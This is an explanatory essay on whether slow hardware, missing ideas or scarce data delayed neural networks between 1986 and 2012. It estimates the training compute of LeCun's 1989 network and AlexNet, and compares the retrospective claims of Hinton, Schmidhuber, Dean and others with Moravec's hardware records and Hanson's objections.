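# Did computing power or research ideas limit early neural networks?

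## The question and how training cost is counted

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, and almost all of today's AI uses them. Backpropagation, the usual method for training them, became widely known in 1986, but neural networks came to dominate the field only after 2012. A common explanation for the delay is that researchers had the ideas but their computers were too slow to run networks of a useful size. Others reply that important ideas were still missing, or that there was too little data, and that faster machines alone would have achieved little. The dispute matters for forecasting because anyone who thinks hardware limited past progress has a reason to predict future progress from hardware too.

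### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its output. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer has ten units, one per digit. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does.

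Training starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for thousands or millions of examples. The hard part is working out which way to change a weight in the middle of the network, because its effect on the output depends on the layers after it.

Backpropagation solves this by working backward from the output. Suppose a connection with weight w carries the output x of one unit to a second unit in the next layer, adding w × x to the second unit's sum. After the forward pass, the program computes an error signal d for each unit, which is how much the final error would change if that unit's sum rose slightly. For the last layer, d follows directly from the difference between the output and the right answer. The gradient for the weight, which gives the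 direction and size of its correction, is the second unit's d multiplied by x. To get the first unit's error signal, the program adds up w × d over all the connections leaving that unit, using the d of each receiving unit, and multiplies the total by the slope of the first unit's fixed function. It repeats these steps for each earlier layer until it reaches the input.

A "deep" network has several layers between input and output. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, researchers in the late 1950s worked with single-layer networks, which could not express complex computations, and in the 1960s nobody knew how to train networks with more layers efficiently.

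### From 1986 to 2012

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in a 1986 paper, although others had found the basic idea earlier. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, used it to train a network that read digits from US mail, and by the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with LeCun's technology. Attempts on larger and more complex images went badly. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way to classify data, and neural networks lost favour. Interest revived from 2006, when Hinton and collaborators showed that they could train a deep network by first preparing it one layer at a time. In 2012 AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field then adopted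 neural networks.

Treating 2012 as the turning point is partly a convention. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) date the start of the deep learning era to 2010. They point out that some groups were already training networks in the mid-2000s on graphics processing units (GPUs, video-game chips that do many simple operations in parallel), that networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010, and that speech recognition researchers were switching to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

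### Three claims about the delay

"Computers were too slow" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest of them often does duty for the boldest.

The mildest claim, the necessity claim, is that deep learning's later successes needed far more compute than anyone used for neural networks before about 2010. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. A modern method that reached AlexNet's accuracy with only as much compute as a 1989 network used would refute the claim. A large gap in compute between early and late networks only partly supports it, since the first people to succeed may use more than they need. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that improved methods later matched AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute. Even that would be some 160,000 times as much as LeCun's 1989 network used, on the figures worked out below,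 so the necessity claim looks secure, at least for recognising photographs.

The bottleneck claim goes further, holding that more compute would have brought the successes earlier even to researchers who knew only the methods of their time. If the extra compute was useless without ideas that nobody yet had, this claim is false, even if the necessity claim is true. The best evidence for the bottleneck claim would be old network designs that perform well when enlarged and trained on modern machines. Evidence against it would include old methods that stall at any size and cases where researchers had much faster machines but got little out of them. The claim also needs a date, because researchers knew a good deal more in 2006 than in 1986.

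Understanding AI's history leans towards the claim that computing power was the bottleneck. It attributes the difference between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s mostly to size, with few changes of design. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, while a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000. But it adds that even if LeCun had somehow built a computer able to train a network as large as AlexNet, he would have lacked the images to do it. If so, more computing power would not have been enough without more data.

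The boldest claim, compute-alone, is that growth in compute was the main driver and that the necessary ideas were minor or would have followed from it. Testing this requires measuring ideas and compute on the same scale. The compute-equivalent gain makes this possible by giving the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. OpenAI's figure of 44, for example, covers several years of improvements combined. Small gains would support the compute-alone claim, as would ideas that several groups found as soon as machines were fast enough to try them. An idea that brought a large gain and needed no new machine to discover, but still arrived decades late, would be evidence against it.

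The effects of ideas and compute are hard to separate even within a single paper. LeCun and colleagues compared their digit reader with a plainer network in which every unit connected to all units of the neighbouring layers. Their network misread 5.0% of the test digits, and the plainer one misread 8.1%. They credited the improvement to their design, which forces many connections to share one weight. Both networks had about 10,000 adjustable weights, but theirs had six times as many connections and so needed about six times as much arithmetic for each example. A reader could fairly attribute the improvement to either the idea or the extra compute.

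### Old methods on new machines, new methods on old machines

The cleanest way to separate the effects of computing power and ideas is to combine the methods of one period with the computing power of another. One experiment runs early methods on later machines. If they succeed, that supports the bottleneck claim. The other experiment runs later methods within the limits of an early machine. If they succeed, the early machines were adequate and the know-how was missing, which contradicts the necessity claim. If both experiments succeed, either better methods or better machines would have been enough, and if both fail, progress needed both.

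*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) ran the reverse experiment in chess by slowing down a modern program, rated about 3,400 points, step by step. The program's rating dropped below 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, only at 68 million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a 486 processor running at 100 MHz. An ordinary PC of the mid-1990s could therefore have played at the champion's level if anyone had known how to write the program. This is a hardware overhang, a state in which existing machines could run far more capable systems than anyone has yet built. The overhang in chess was at most a little over ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. It was smaller on still older PCs, where even the best program can do little.

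That shrinking may also occur with neural networks. Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain grows as more compute is used, and a trial on a tiny network will make such a method look worthless. The two experiments can therefore give different answers. An experimenter who runs an old network on a modern machine must also decide whether to train it on a modern dataset, without which most of the extra compute may be useless.

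### Counting operations

Comparing computation across decades requires a unit that does not depend on the machine. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

The cost of training follows from the description of backpropagation above. In the forward direction each connection takes one multiplication (w × x) and one addition to the receiving unit's sum. Going backwards it takes a multiplication and an addition for the weight's gradient (d × x), and another pair to pass the error signal to the layer before (w × d). That makes six operations for each connection and each presentation of an example:

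training compute ≈ 6 × connections × examples × passes through the examples

Epoch AI, a research organisation that records the compute used to train notable AI systems, gives this rule in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The factor of six is an approximation. The backward pass usually takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, but the ratio can be anywhere from one to three, according to *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for neural networks*. The ratio is lower for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass errors back to. It is higher when the program updates the weights after every example and the connections do not share weights.

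Connections, and not parameters, are the right thing to count. LeCun's digit reader was a convolutional network: it slides the same small set of weights across the image, so that a pattern it has learned to detect in one corner it can detect anywhere. One parameter then serves many connections, and the machine has to do the arithmetic for each of them. LeCun and colleagues describe the network fully enough to count:

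| Layer | Units | Connections per unit | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 768 | 26 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer | 192 | 201 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 30 | 193 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output layer | 10 | 31 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | | | 64,660 | 9,760 |

They trained it on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and went through the set 23 times, for a total of 167,693 presentations. Six operations for each of 64,660 connections is 387,960 per presentation, or about 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP for the whole run. Counting six operations for each of the 9,760 parameters instead would have given less than a sixth of that. Training took three days (259,200 seconds) on a Sun-4/260 workstation, so the machine averaged about 250,000 useful operations per second.

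The rule is a good approximation here. The total changes by only about 5% if we leave out the error signals that the first layer doesn't need to compute and add the arithmetic for updating 9,760 weights after every example. The group also used a refined training procedure that estimates how sharply the error curves, and the rule doesn't count any arithmetic this added.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives two estimates for AlexNet. The first multiplies 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image by 1.2 million images, 90 passes and the same factor of six, which gives 470 petaFLOP, or 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The second uses the hardware and training time. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained the network for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Assuming the cards did useful work at a third of that peak, the total is 500 petaFLOP, close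 to the first estimate despite the different inputs.

| | LeCun's digit reader (1989) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add pairs per example, forwards | 64,660 | 750 million | 11,600 |
| Presentations of an example | 167,693 | 108 million | 640 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.5 × 10^10 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 7 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | 1.8 |
| Average speed (FLOP/s) | 250,000 | 10^12 | 4 million |

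Longer training time explains almost none of the factor of seven million, because the Toronto group waited less than twice as long as the group at Bell Labs. The first two rows also show that a larger network explains only part of the increase. AlexNet's training used 640 times as many presentations, mostly because there were about 165 times as many images to learn from. A researcher in 1989 with a machine four million times faster but the same 7,291 digits would have had no obvious use for the extra computing power.

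This ratio is so large that counting errors hardly matter. OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012 and within an order of magnitude for older ones. If both estimates were off by the maximum and both errors inflated the ratio, AlexNet would still have used more than 200,000 times as much compute. Such figures leave out the compute used for experiments. Sevilla and colleagues record only the final training run of each system, although researchers often train a network many times to find settings that work.

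### Moore's law and the compute researchers used

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip of a given size doubles about every two years. Sevilla and colleagues note that people often simplify it to a doubling of computing performance. In arguments about neural networks, people tend to use the term for any of four quantities, which have grown at different rates.

Moore's law describes transistor counts. Chip speed also depends on what the transistors do. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in sequence, while each GTX 580 had 512 small units that worked in parallel, which suits the many independent multiplications of a neural network. Price-performance is the speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and it can jump when sales in a mass market, such as video games, fund the development of a chip that turns out to suit another purpose. OpenAI's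 *AI and efficiency* treats Moore's law as a measure of cost and equates it with an 11-fold improvement over the years after 2012. The compute that researchers used also depends on how many chips they ran, for how long, and how well their programs kept the chips busy.

The compute used can fall far below what a chip's peak speed would allow, as it did at Bell Labs. LeCun and colleagues ran their finished digit reader on a signal-processing chip with a peak speed of 25 million FLOP/s, a hundred times the average speed of their training run. The chip classified a little over 30 digits a second, which works out at about 4 million FLOP/s. Its speed doesn't establish that they could have trained the network on it, because the board had 256 kilobytes of memory and the training images would have filled seven times that at one byte per pixel.

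The training compute of notable systems grew at about the pace of Moore's law for decades. Sevilla and colleagues find that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, and about every 6 months afterwards. The early trend is a rough guide because it rests on only 19 systems, but LeCun's digit reader falls almost exactly on the trend line, which passes through roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP in 1989. Extended to 2012, the line is still below 10^15 FLOP, and AlexNet used at least 500 times more than that.

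Moore's law explains only part of the difference in training compute between the two networks. A doubling every two years from 1989 to 2012 gives a factor of about 3,000, which leaves a factor of more than 2,000 unexplained. OpenAI attributes the slower growth before 2012 both to limits on the compute researchers could use and to their limited willingness to spend on larger experiments, and it notes that few people in machine learning used GPUs then. Nvidia, which made AlexNet's cards, had announced a platform in 2006 for programming its GPUs for purposes other than graphics. Some of the jump in 2012 therefore came from researchers adopting a kind of hardware already sold to gamers.

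## What the researchers themselves said

Several people who worked on neural networks before 2012 now blame slow computers for delaying the field. In the 1980s and 1990s, they and their critics put more of the blame on the methods. Those looking back know which approach worked, but most of them had backed it. Their estimates also vary widely, from computers being a thousand times too slow to a million times too slow.

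### Before 2000: how fast the cost grew

Researchers complained about speed. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) called slowness a common complaint about backpropagation and wrote that large applications could take days or weeks to train. AlexNet later took five to six days, so some users of neural networks in the 1990s waited about as long for much smaller networks. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued since the 1970s that AI's computers were far too weak. But how much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly the computation needed for training grows with the size of the network, and leading figures of the late 1980s were pessimistic about that.

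Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of ways to train neural networks, judged backpropagation "inadequate, in its current form, for larger tasks". He estimated that training time on an ordinary computer grew very roughly as the cube of the number of weights, N. Running one example forwards and backwards takes time proportional to N. A network with more weights can store more, so the number of examples needed to fill it also grows with N. And he had observed that the number of times the program had to correct the weights grew about as fast:

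training time ∝ N (work per example) × N (examples) × N (rounds of correction) = N³

By this rule, a machine a thousand times faster can train a network only ten times larger in the same time, and a machine a million times faster can train one only a hundred times larger. Hinton expected much more from modularity, which means building a network out of parts, than from refinements of backpropagation. He also had some hope for hardware. Two researchers were making a chip to run a Boltzmann machine, a type of network that learned more slowly than backpropagation networks. The chip was meant to run about a million times as fast as a simulation on a VAX minicomputer. Hinton wrote that such chips "may make it possible" to tackle practical problems, especially when combined with modular methods. So he wanted a better method even with a millionfold speed-up in prospect, which fits the necessity claim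 and counts against the bottleneck claim.

The cubic rule seems to have greatly overestimated how much computation larger networks would need. AlexNet had about 6,100 times as many parameters as LeCun's 1989 digit reader, so the rule implies about 2 × 10^11 times as much computation. The actual factor was about seven million, because the number of images and the number of passes through them grew far less than the rule assumes. The comparison is loose, since the two networks had different tasks and AlexNet used newer techniques. Still, anyone who believed the rule in 1989 would have underestimated how much faster computers could help.

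Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert feared something worse than cubic growth, that success on small problems might not carry over to large ones. They argued this in an epilogue to *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book proving limits on simple networks, which they reissued in 1988 at the height of the new enthusiasm. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) explains that they kept the text of the 1972 printing and added a prologue and the epilogue because they felt that people had missed the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself.

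One of the book's theorems illustrates the worry. In the machines it covers, each hidden unit checks whether all the pixels in a fixed set are bright, and an output unit computes a weighted sum of the results. Suppose this sum must be at least 1 when the number of bright pixels is odd and at most 0 when it is even. With n pixels, the largest weight must then be at least 2^(n−1), which is 256 for a 3 by 3 grid and about 6 × 10^76 for a 16 by 16 grid, the size of LeCun's digits. Minsky and Papert wrote that when the weights take more memory than a list of all the pictures would, this "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction".

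The theorem does not cover every network. If one hidden unit responds to one or more bright pixels, the next to two or more, and so on, the output unit can get the right answer with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. So the 1988 warning about multilayer networks was a judgement that did not follow from this proof. If the warning had been right, the bottleneck claim would be false, since no plausible increase in speed could keep up with a workload that doubles with every added pixel. Minsky also had an objection that faster machines could not meet. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, written around 1990, he called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well".

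In the 1990s the case against neural networks became more practical. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues list the objections to backpropagation from that time in the slides of a 2012 course, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. People said that it made poor use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks, and that support vector machines worked better, took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a more impressive theory. The results were repeatable because a support vector machine compares a new input with its training examples by a fixed formula and learns only how much each comparison should count. That leaves one layer of weights to set, and this training problem has a single best solution, which the program can find every time. Backpropagation starts from random weights, so it may reach a different solution on each run.

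In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs and had co-written LeCun's 1989 paper, made a bet with Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large backpropagation networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that there would not, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton showed the written bet in his 2012 lecture and said that both men had been wrong, because the real limit was the size of computers and datasets.

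### After 2006: the blame moves to hardware

Hinton came to this view late. In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (2006), he wrote that earlier attempts at a general learning algorithm had "suffered from serious computational weaknesses", and offered new methods that worked efficiently in networks with many layers and millions of connections. His remedy at the time was to prepare networks layer by layer on unlabelled data, the method that revived interest in neural networks.

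Six years later, Hinton and colleagues gave "the real reasons" backpropagation failed in the 1990s: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and started from badly chosen weights. The next lecture in the course nevertheless repeated the 1989 complaint that learning time scales badly, and added that training can get stuck at a poor solution.

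Hinton's 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give a longer list of reasons, with larger numbers. "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed," he wrote of backpropagation as it stood in 1986. By his account, the datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. Researchers had also set the initial weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong non-linearity (the fixed function in each unit).

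Two of these four reasons are ideas, and both affect the error signal. Backpropagation multiplies this signal at every layer by a weight and by the slope of the fixed function. The slope of the usual S-shaped function is at most 1/4, so in a chain of units joined by weights of 1, the signal shrinks at least fourfold per layer, to less than a thousandth after five layers. Smaller weights make it fade faster. As a result, the early layers learn almost nothing. Better-scaled initial weights keep the signal from fading. The rectified linear unit does too, because it passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active.

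A programmer in 1986 could have coded either change. Hinton's list therefore supports the necessity claim but counts against the bottleneck claim for that year, unless a large enough increase in compute could have made up for bad starting weights and the wrong function. It counts even more strongly against the compute-alone claim. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates rectified linear units to 1969 and the diagnosis of the fading signal to 1991. Rectified linear units were not widely used until some forty years later, although they need little computing power.

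Although Jürgen Schmidhuber's group developed several of the methods in that history, he puts great weight on hardware. Under the heading "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" he argues that the recent successes of deep learning used algorithms from the last millennium and would have been impossible without faster computers. He estimates that computation has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, when Konrad Zuse's Z3 performed about one operation per second. Taken literally, his argument is that faster computers were necessary. He also holds that nearly all the fundamental concepts existed by 2000, which supports the stronger claim that computing power was the bottleneck, but only from the 1990s onwards, because he dates many of the important ideas to 1990 and 1991. In his next section, he adds that putting the mathematics to work on modern hardware also took a lot of software engineering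 and clever algorithms.

Danny Hillis comes closest to saying that computing power alone limited early neural networks. He co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors working in parallel, and neural networks were one use he had in mind. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, an interview recorded in 2016, he said that people tried neural networks on the machine but it was thousands of times too slow. He described today's systems as running "pretty much the same algorithms". This is weak evidence that later ideas were minor, because Hillis designed computers and gives no details of the algorithms he means.

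Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, had argued that adding processors brings diminishing returns. Hillis replies that Amdahl assumed a problem of fixed size, whereas in practice people with bigger machines took on bigger problems, including neural networks, with more data. This defence of large machines works only where the extra data exist, which complicates the view that computing power was the limit.

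In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Jeff Dean (2022), later the head of Google's AI research, recalls his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training one neural network on many processors at once. He was convinced that neural networks "simply needed more computational power" and hoped that 64 processors instead of one would let them solve more interesting problems. The thesis shows that he already thought computing power was the bottleneck in 1990, so this part of his account isn't hindsight. He now thinks the networks needed about a million times more computing power, which means he underestimated the shortfall by a factor of about 16,000. A researcher who had tested his belief with 64 processors would probably have concluded that it was wrong.

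In 2017 Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who had doubted that neural networks could compete, recalled a joke that having "neural networks" in the title hurt a paper's chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Before 2012 he had told Hinton that only results on real-world datasets would convince computer-vision researchers. In retrospect he thought the networks' main design features had not changed since the 1980s. He acknowledged technical innovations such as rectified linear units, but gave much of the credit to "big data" and "big computation". Earlier labelled image collections had been too small to train networks with millions of parameters, but ImageNet was large enough. His account supports the necessity claim, but it supports the bottleneck claim only if the extra compute had come with extra data.

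### Interests and hindsight

An inventor whose method did poorly for decades gets more credit if all it lacked was a faster machine. Schmidhuber admits that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest, since it features his own team prominently, and Hillis was describing a machine he had built. Researchers also disagree about who invented backpropagation. Schmidhuber names Seppo Linnainmaa, who published it in 1970, while Hinton and colleagues list several others, from Bryson and Ho in 1969 to Rumelhart's group in 1985, and leave Linnainmaa out.

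The critics had reputations to protect too. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) described how dramatically the tone of discussion about AI shifted as neural networks came back. He retold their supporters' version of history as the story of Snow White, in which he and Minsky had supposedly killed the princess. In his telling, they brought back the heart of a pig instead. He meant that their book had shown the limits of one-layer networks, and readers took it as proof that the whole approach was dead. Malik had a similar but milder interest, because the sceptics had been right to wait if the necessary data and machines arrived only around 2012.

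Malik is also the only one of the later witnesses who had bet against neural networks. The others had committed early to neural networks or to the machines for them, and events proved them right. People who left the field in the 1990s might remember other obstacles. Some insiders did take the critics seriously. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, describes going back to the book to learn what Minsky and Papert had understood about neural-network research dying out, which had happened twice by then.

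Hinton also changed his view of which ideas mattered. In 2006 he presented layer-by-layer preparation as part of the solution. By 2015, in *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he considered it unnecessary to make training work, though still helpful when labelled data are scarce. Since he revised the importance of a method he had introduced that much in nine years, a recollection that the ideas were already in place in 1986 deserves some caution.

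### How much too slow?

| Witness | Year of statement | Machines in question | Shortfall in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | 2012 | 1990s | thousands |
| *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* | 2015 | 1986 | millions |
| Hillis, in Web of Stories | 2016 | Connection Machine | "thousands", then "a thousand, maybe a million" |
| Dean | 2022 | 1990 | about a million |

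Much of the gap between Hinton's two figures comes from their dates, since the first is about the 1990s and the second about 1986. At Schmidhuber's rate of a factor of ten every five years, the decade from 1986 to 1996 accounts for a factor of a hundred. The remaining factor of about ten could come from the imprecision of words like "thousands" and "millions". Hillis, however, went from a thousand to a million within a few sentences about the same machine. Neither Hinton nor Hillis gave a calculation for either of his figures.

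A figure like this also depends on the method. AlexNet's graphics cards were four million times faster than LeCun's workstation, which agrees well with "millions". But with the later methods that need 44 times less compute, the workstation was only about 90,000 times too slow.

Dean's explanation does not fully account for the millionfold increase in computing power. He credits Moore's law with providing powerful enough computers from about 2008. Doubling every two years for eighteen years gives a factor of about 500, and Schmidhuber's faster rate gives about 4,000. Dean also cites a 2008 experiment in which a GPU ran some learning algorithms up to 72.6 times as fast as the best program on an ordinary processor. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives about 290,000, which is within a factor of four of a million, but a good part of that increase came from researchers choosing a different kind of chip.

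## The computers that AI researchers had

Researchers remember their computers as anywhere from a thousand to a million times too slow, so it helps to look at the machines themselves. The best-known record is by the roboticist Moravec (1998), who estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. Over the same period, he wrote, the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. The record for neural networks is more mixed, because by the late 1980s a few groups were training them on machines thousands of times faster than a workstation.

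### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The table follows Moravec's account of the typical AI computer in each period. The 1970s price comes from a later recollection, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Period | Machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | similar to a supercomputer of 1998 | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
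| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

A supercomputer of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars, so the price of 1 MIPS had fallen by a factor of tens of thousands. AI laboratories used the gain to buy cheaper machines for more people instead of faster machines for a few. In *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to his chart of these computers, Moravec adds that funding shrank while the number of machines grew. Military support for research dropped at the end of the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the early 1980s, more groups had to share it.

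He also blamed habit and researchers' belief that the early computers should have been fast enough. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, taught that existing computers were adequate and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Some researchers had slow computers partly because they believed that ideas were the limit, so the freeze alone can't show whether that belief was wrong.

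By 1990 there was little point in buying a computer for less than $1,000, and further improvements made computers faster rather than cheaper. Moravec found that the power available to an AI program then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across country. Moravec estimated roughly that a robot could track a white line with 1 MIPS, follow complicated grey patches with 10 MIPS, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed feature detectors at about 10 MIPS, and could learn new typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

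This is a correlation across a few tasks, and both methods and machines improved over the period. LeCun's digit reader fits the scale poorly, since it learned its own feature detectors in 1989. The dates of the freeze are also less certain than they look on the chart. Moravec himself wrote that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, and the Sun-4 that LeCun's group used was one of these faster machines.

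### Chess and the forecast for the 2020s

The freeze did not affect computer chess. A victory was good advertising, so IBM, Cray, AT&T and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue as equal to a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS. He attributed forty years of progress in chess to a handful of good ideas and "especially" to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

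The evidence from chess supports him only in part. His figure for Deep Blue is about 44,000 times the 68 MIPS that the modern program used to play at Kasparov's level in the slowed-down chess experiment. The comparison is loose because most of Deep Blue's power came from chips that could only play chess. Still, computer chess made rapid progress by adding hardware, even though far less hardware turned out to be enough.

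Moravec used the human retina to estimate how much computing power would match a whole brain. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would require 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He also expected it to require 100 million megabytes of memory, one byte for each connection between nerve cells. He extended the trend in prices and predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

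Moravec's forecast of speed was good. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in 2025, has a peak speed of about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and several times that in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. His forecast of memory was far too high. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 1/6,000 of his figure. He had assumed that computers would continue to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, as they had for decades.

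The hardware alone has not produced human-level machines. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Those systems also depend on data centres, which Moravec partly foresaw. He expected large central computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and pass on the results.

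His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had also risen a hundredfold. In 1974 he put it at 10^12 operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply that in about ten years. His figure was 10^13 by the mid-1980s and 10^14 by 1998. The trend in prices was much easier to predict than the amount of computing that intelligence would need.

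### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged Moravec's use of the historical record soon after the paper appeared. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI advanced. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest should greatly speed up AI. If it was the largest computer that any researcher could use, Moravec needed evidence about the largest machines from 1960 to 1990, but he had mostly described ordinary ones.

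Moravec answered that AI had never had enough money for supercomputers, and that special parallel machines had disappointed their users, including him. Giving 1% of AI laboratories the computers of the other 99% would have given each 100 times the computing power, equal to about seven years of growth with speeds doubling yearly. But he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that each surviving laboratory would still have had more money than before, so by Moravec's logic progress should still have sped up.

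Moravec replied with a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation of 100 MIPS. Full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, a million times more, and the price of computing halves every year. A million is about 2^20, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each have to wait until year 20. With fewer researchers, each gets a larger share of the computers:

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Hardware is ready in year | Years of research work until then |
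|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 | 140 |

The last column multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years. Firing 99% of the staff would make the hardware available only six years sooner, but would leave less than a hundredth of the research work. Moravec redistributed only the computers and forgot the money saved on salaries, but including it makes each date at most a year earlier. He doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in fourteen years. He therefore accepted that researchers' work mattered as well as hardware, but maintained that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

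Hanson considered this only the start of a model. It lacked a production function, a formula that would give the number of successful trials per year for any number of researchers and any machine speed. One could work out the best plan from that function, the number of trials needed, and the expected fall in hardware prices. Hanson noted that if researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop work at once and hire millions of them when hardware became cheap.

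If computing power was the bottleneck, faster machines would have raised output a good deal with no change in methods. Moravec's chart cannot establish that, because it records how much computing power researchers had but doesn't show how output would have changed if they had had more.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had chosen favourable examples in chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers avoided these fields because they looked limited by processor speed, and worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake", because most human intelligence is unconscious and takes both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether anyone could gather those terabytes as fast as hardware improved. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed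 that bigger systems would require much more data gathering.

Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, who worked on neural networks, called speed "just one necessary condition", agreeing that AI needed fast computers without claiming that speed was the bottleneck. He gave the example of the fifth-generation computer project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines could make per second but produced little. A third commentator, Anders Sandberg, estimated from the wiring of the cortex that matching the brain would take 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

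### Machines for neural networks

Neural-network researchers measured speed in connections per second. During training, processing one connection means taking one weight through the forward and backward passes for one example, which takes about six floating-point operations. LeCun's digit reader trained at about 42,000 connections per second.

Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11*, collected speeds for many of the machines then in use. The table combines some of their figures with the rate of LeCun's run and two figures from *Vector Microprocessors*, slides on hardware that a Berkeley group built for speech recognition.

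| Machine | Million connections per second | Compared with LeCun's run |
|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | 0.027 | 0.6 |
| Sun-3/160 workstation | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| Sun-4/260, LeCun's run | 0.042 | 1 |
| SPARCstation 1 workstation | about 1 | 24 |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 43 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 170 |
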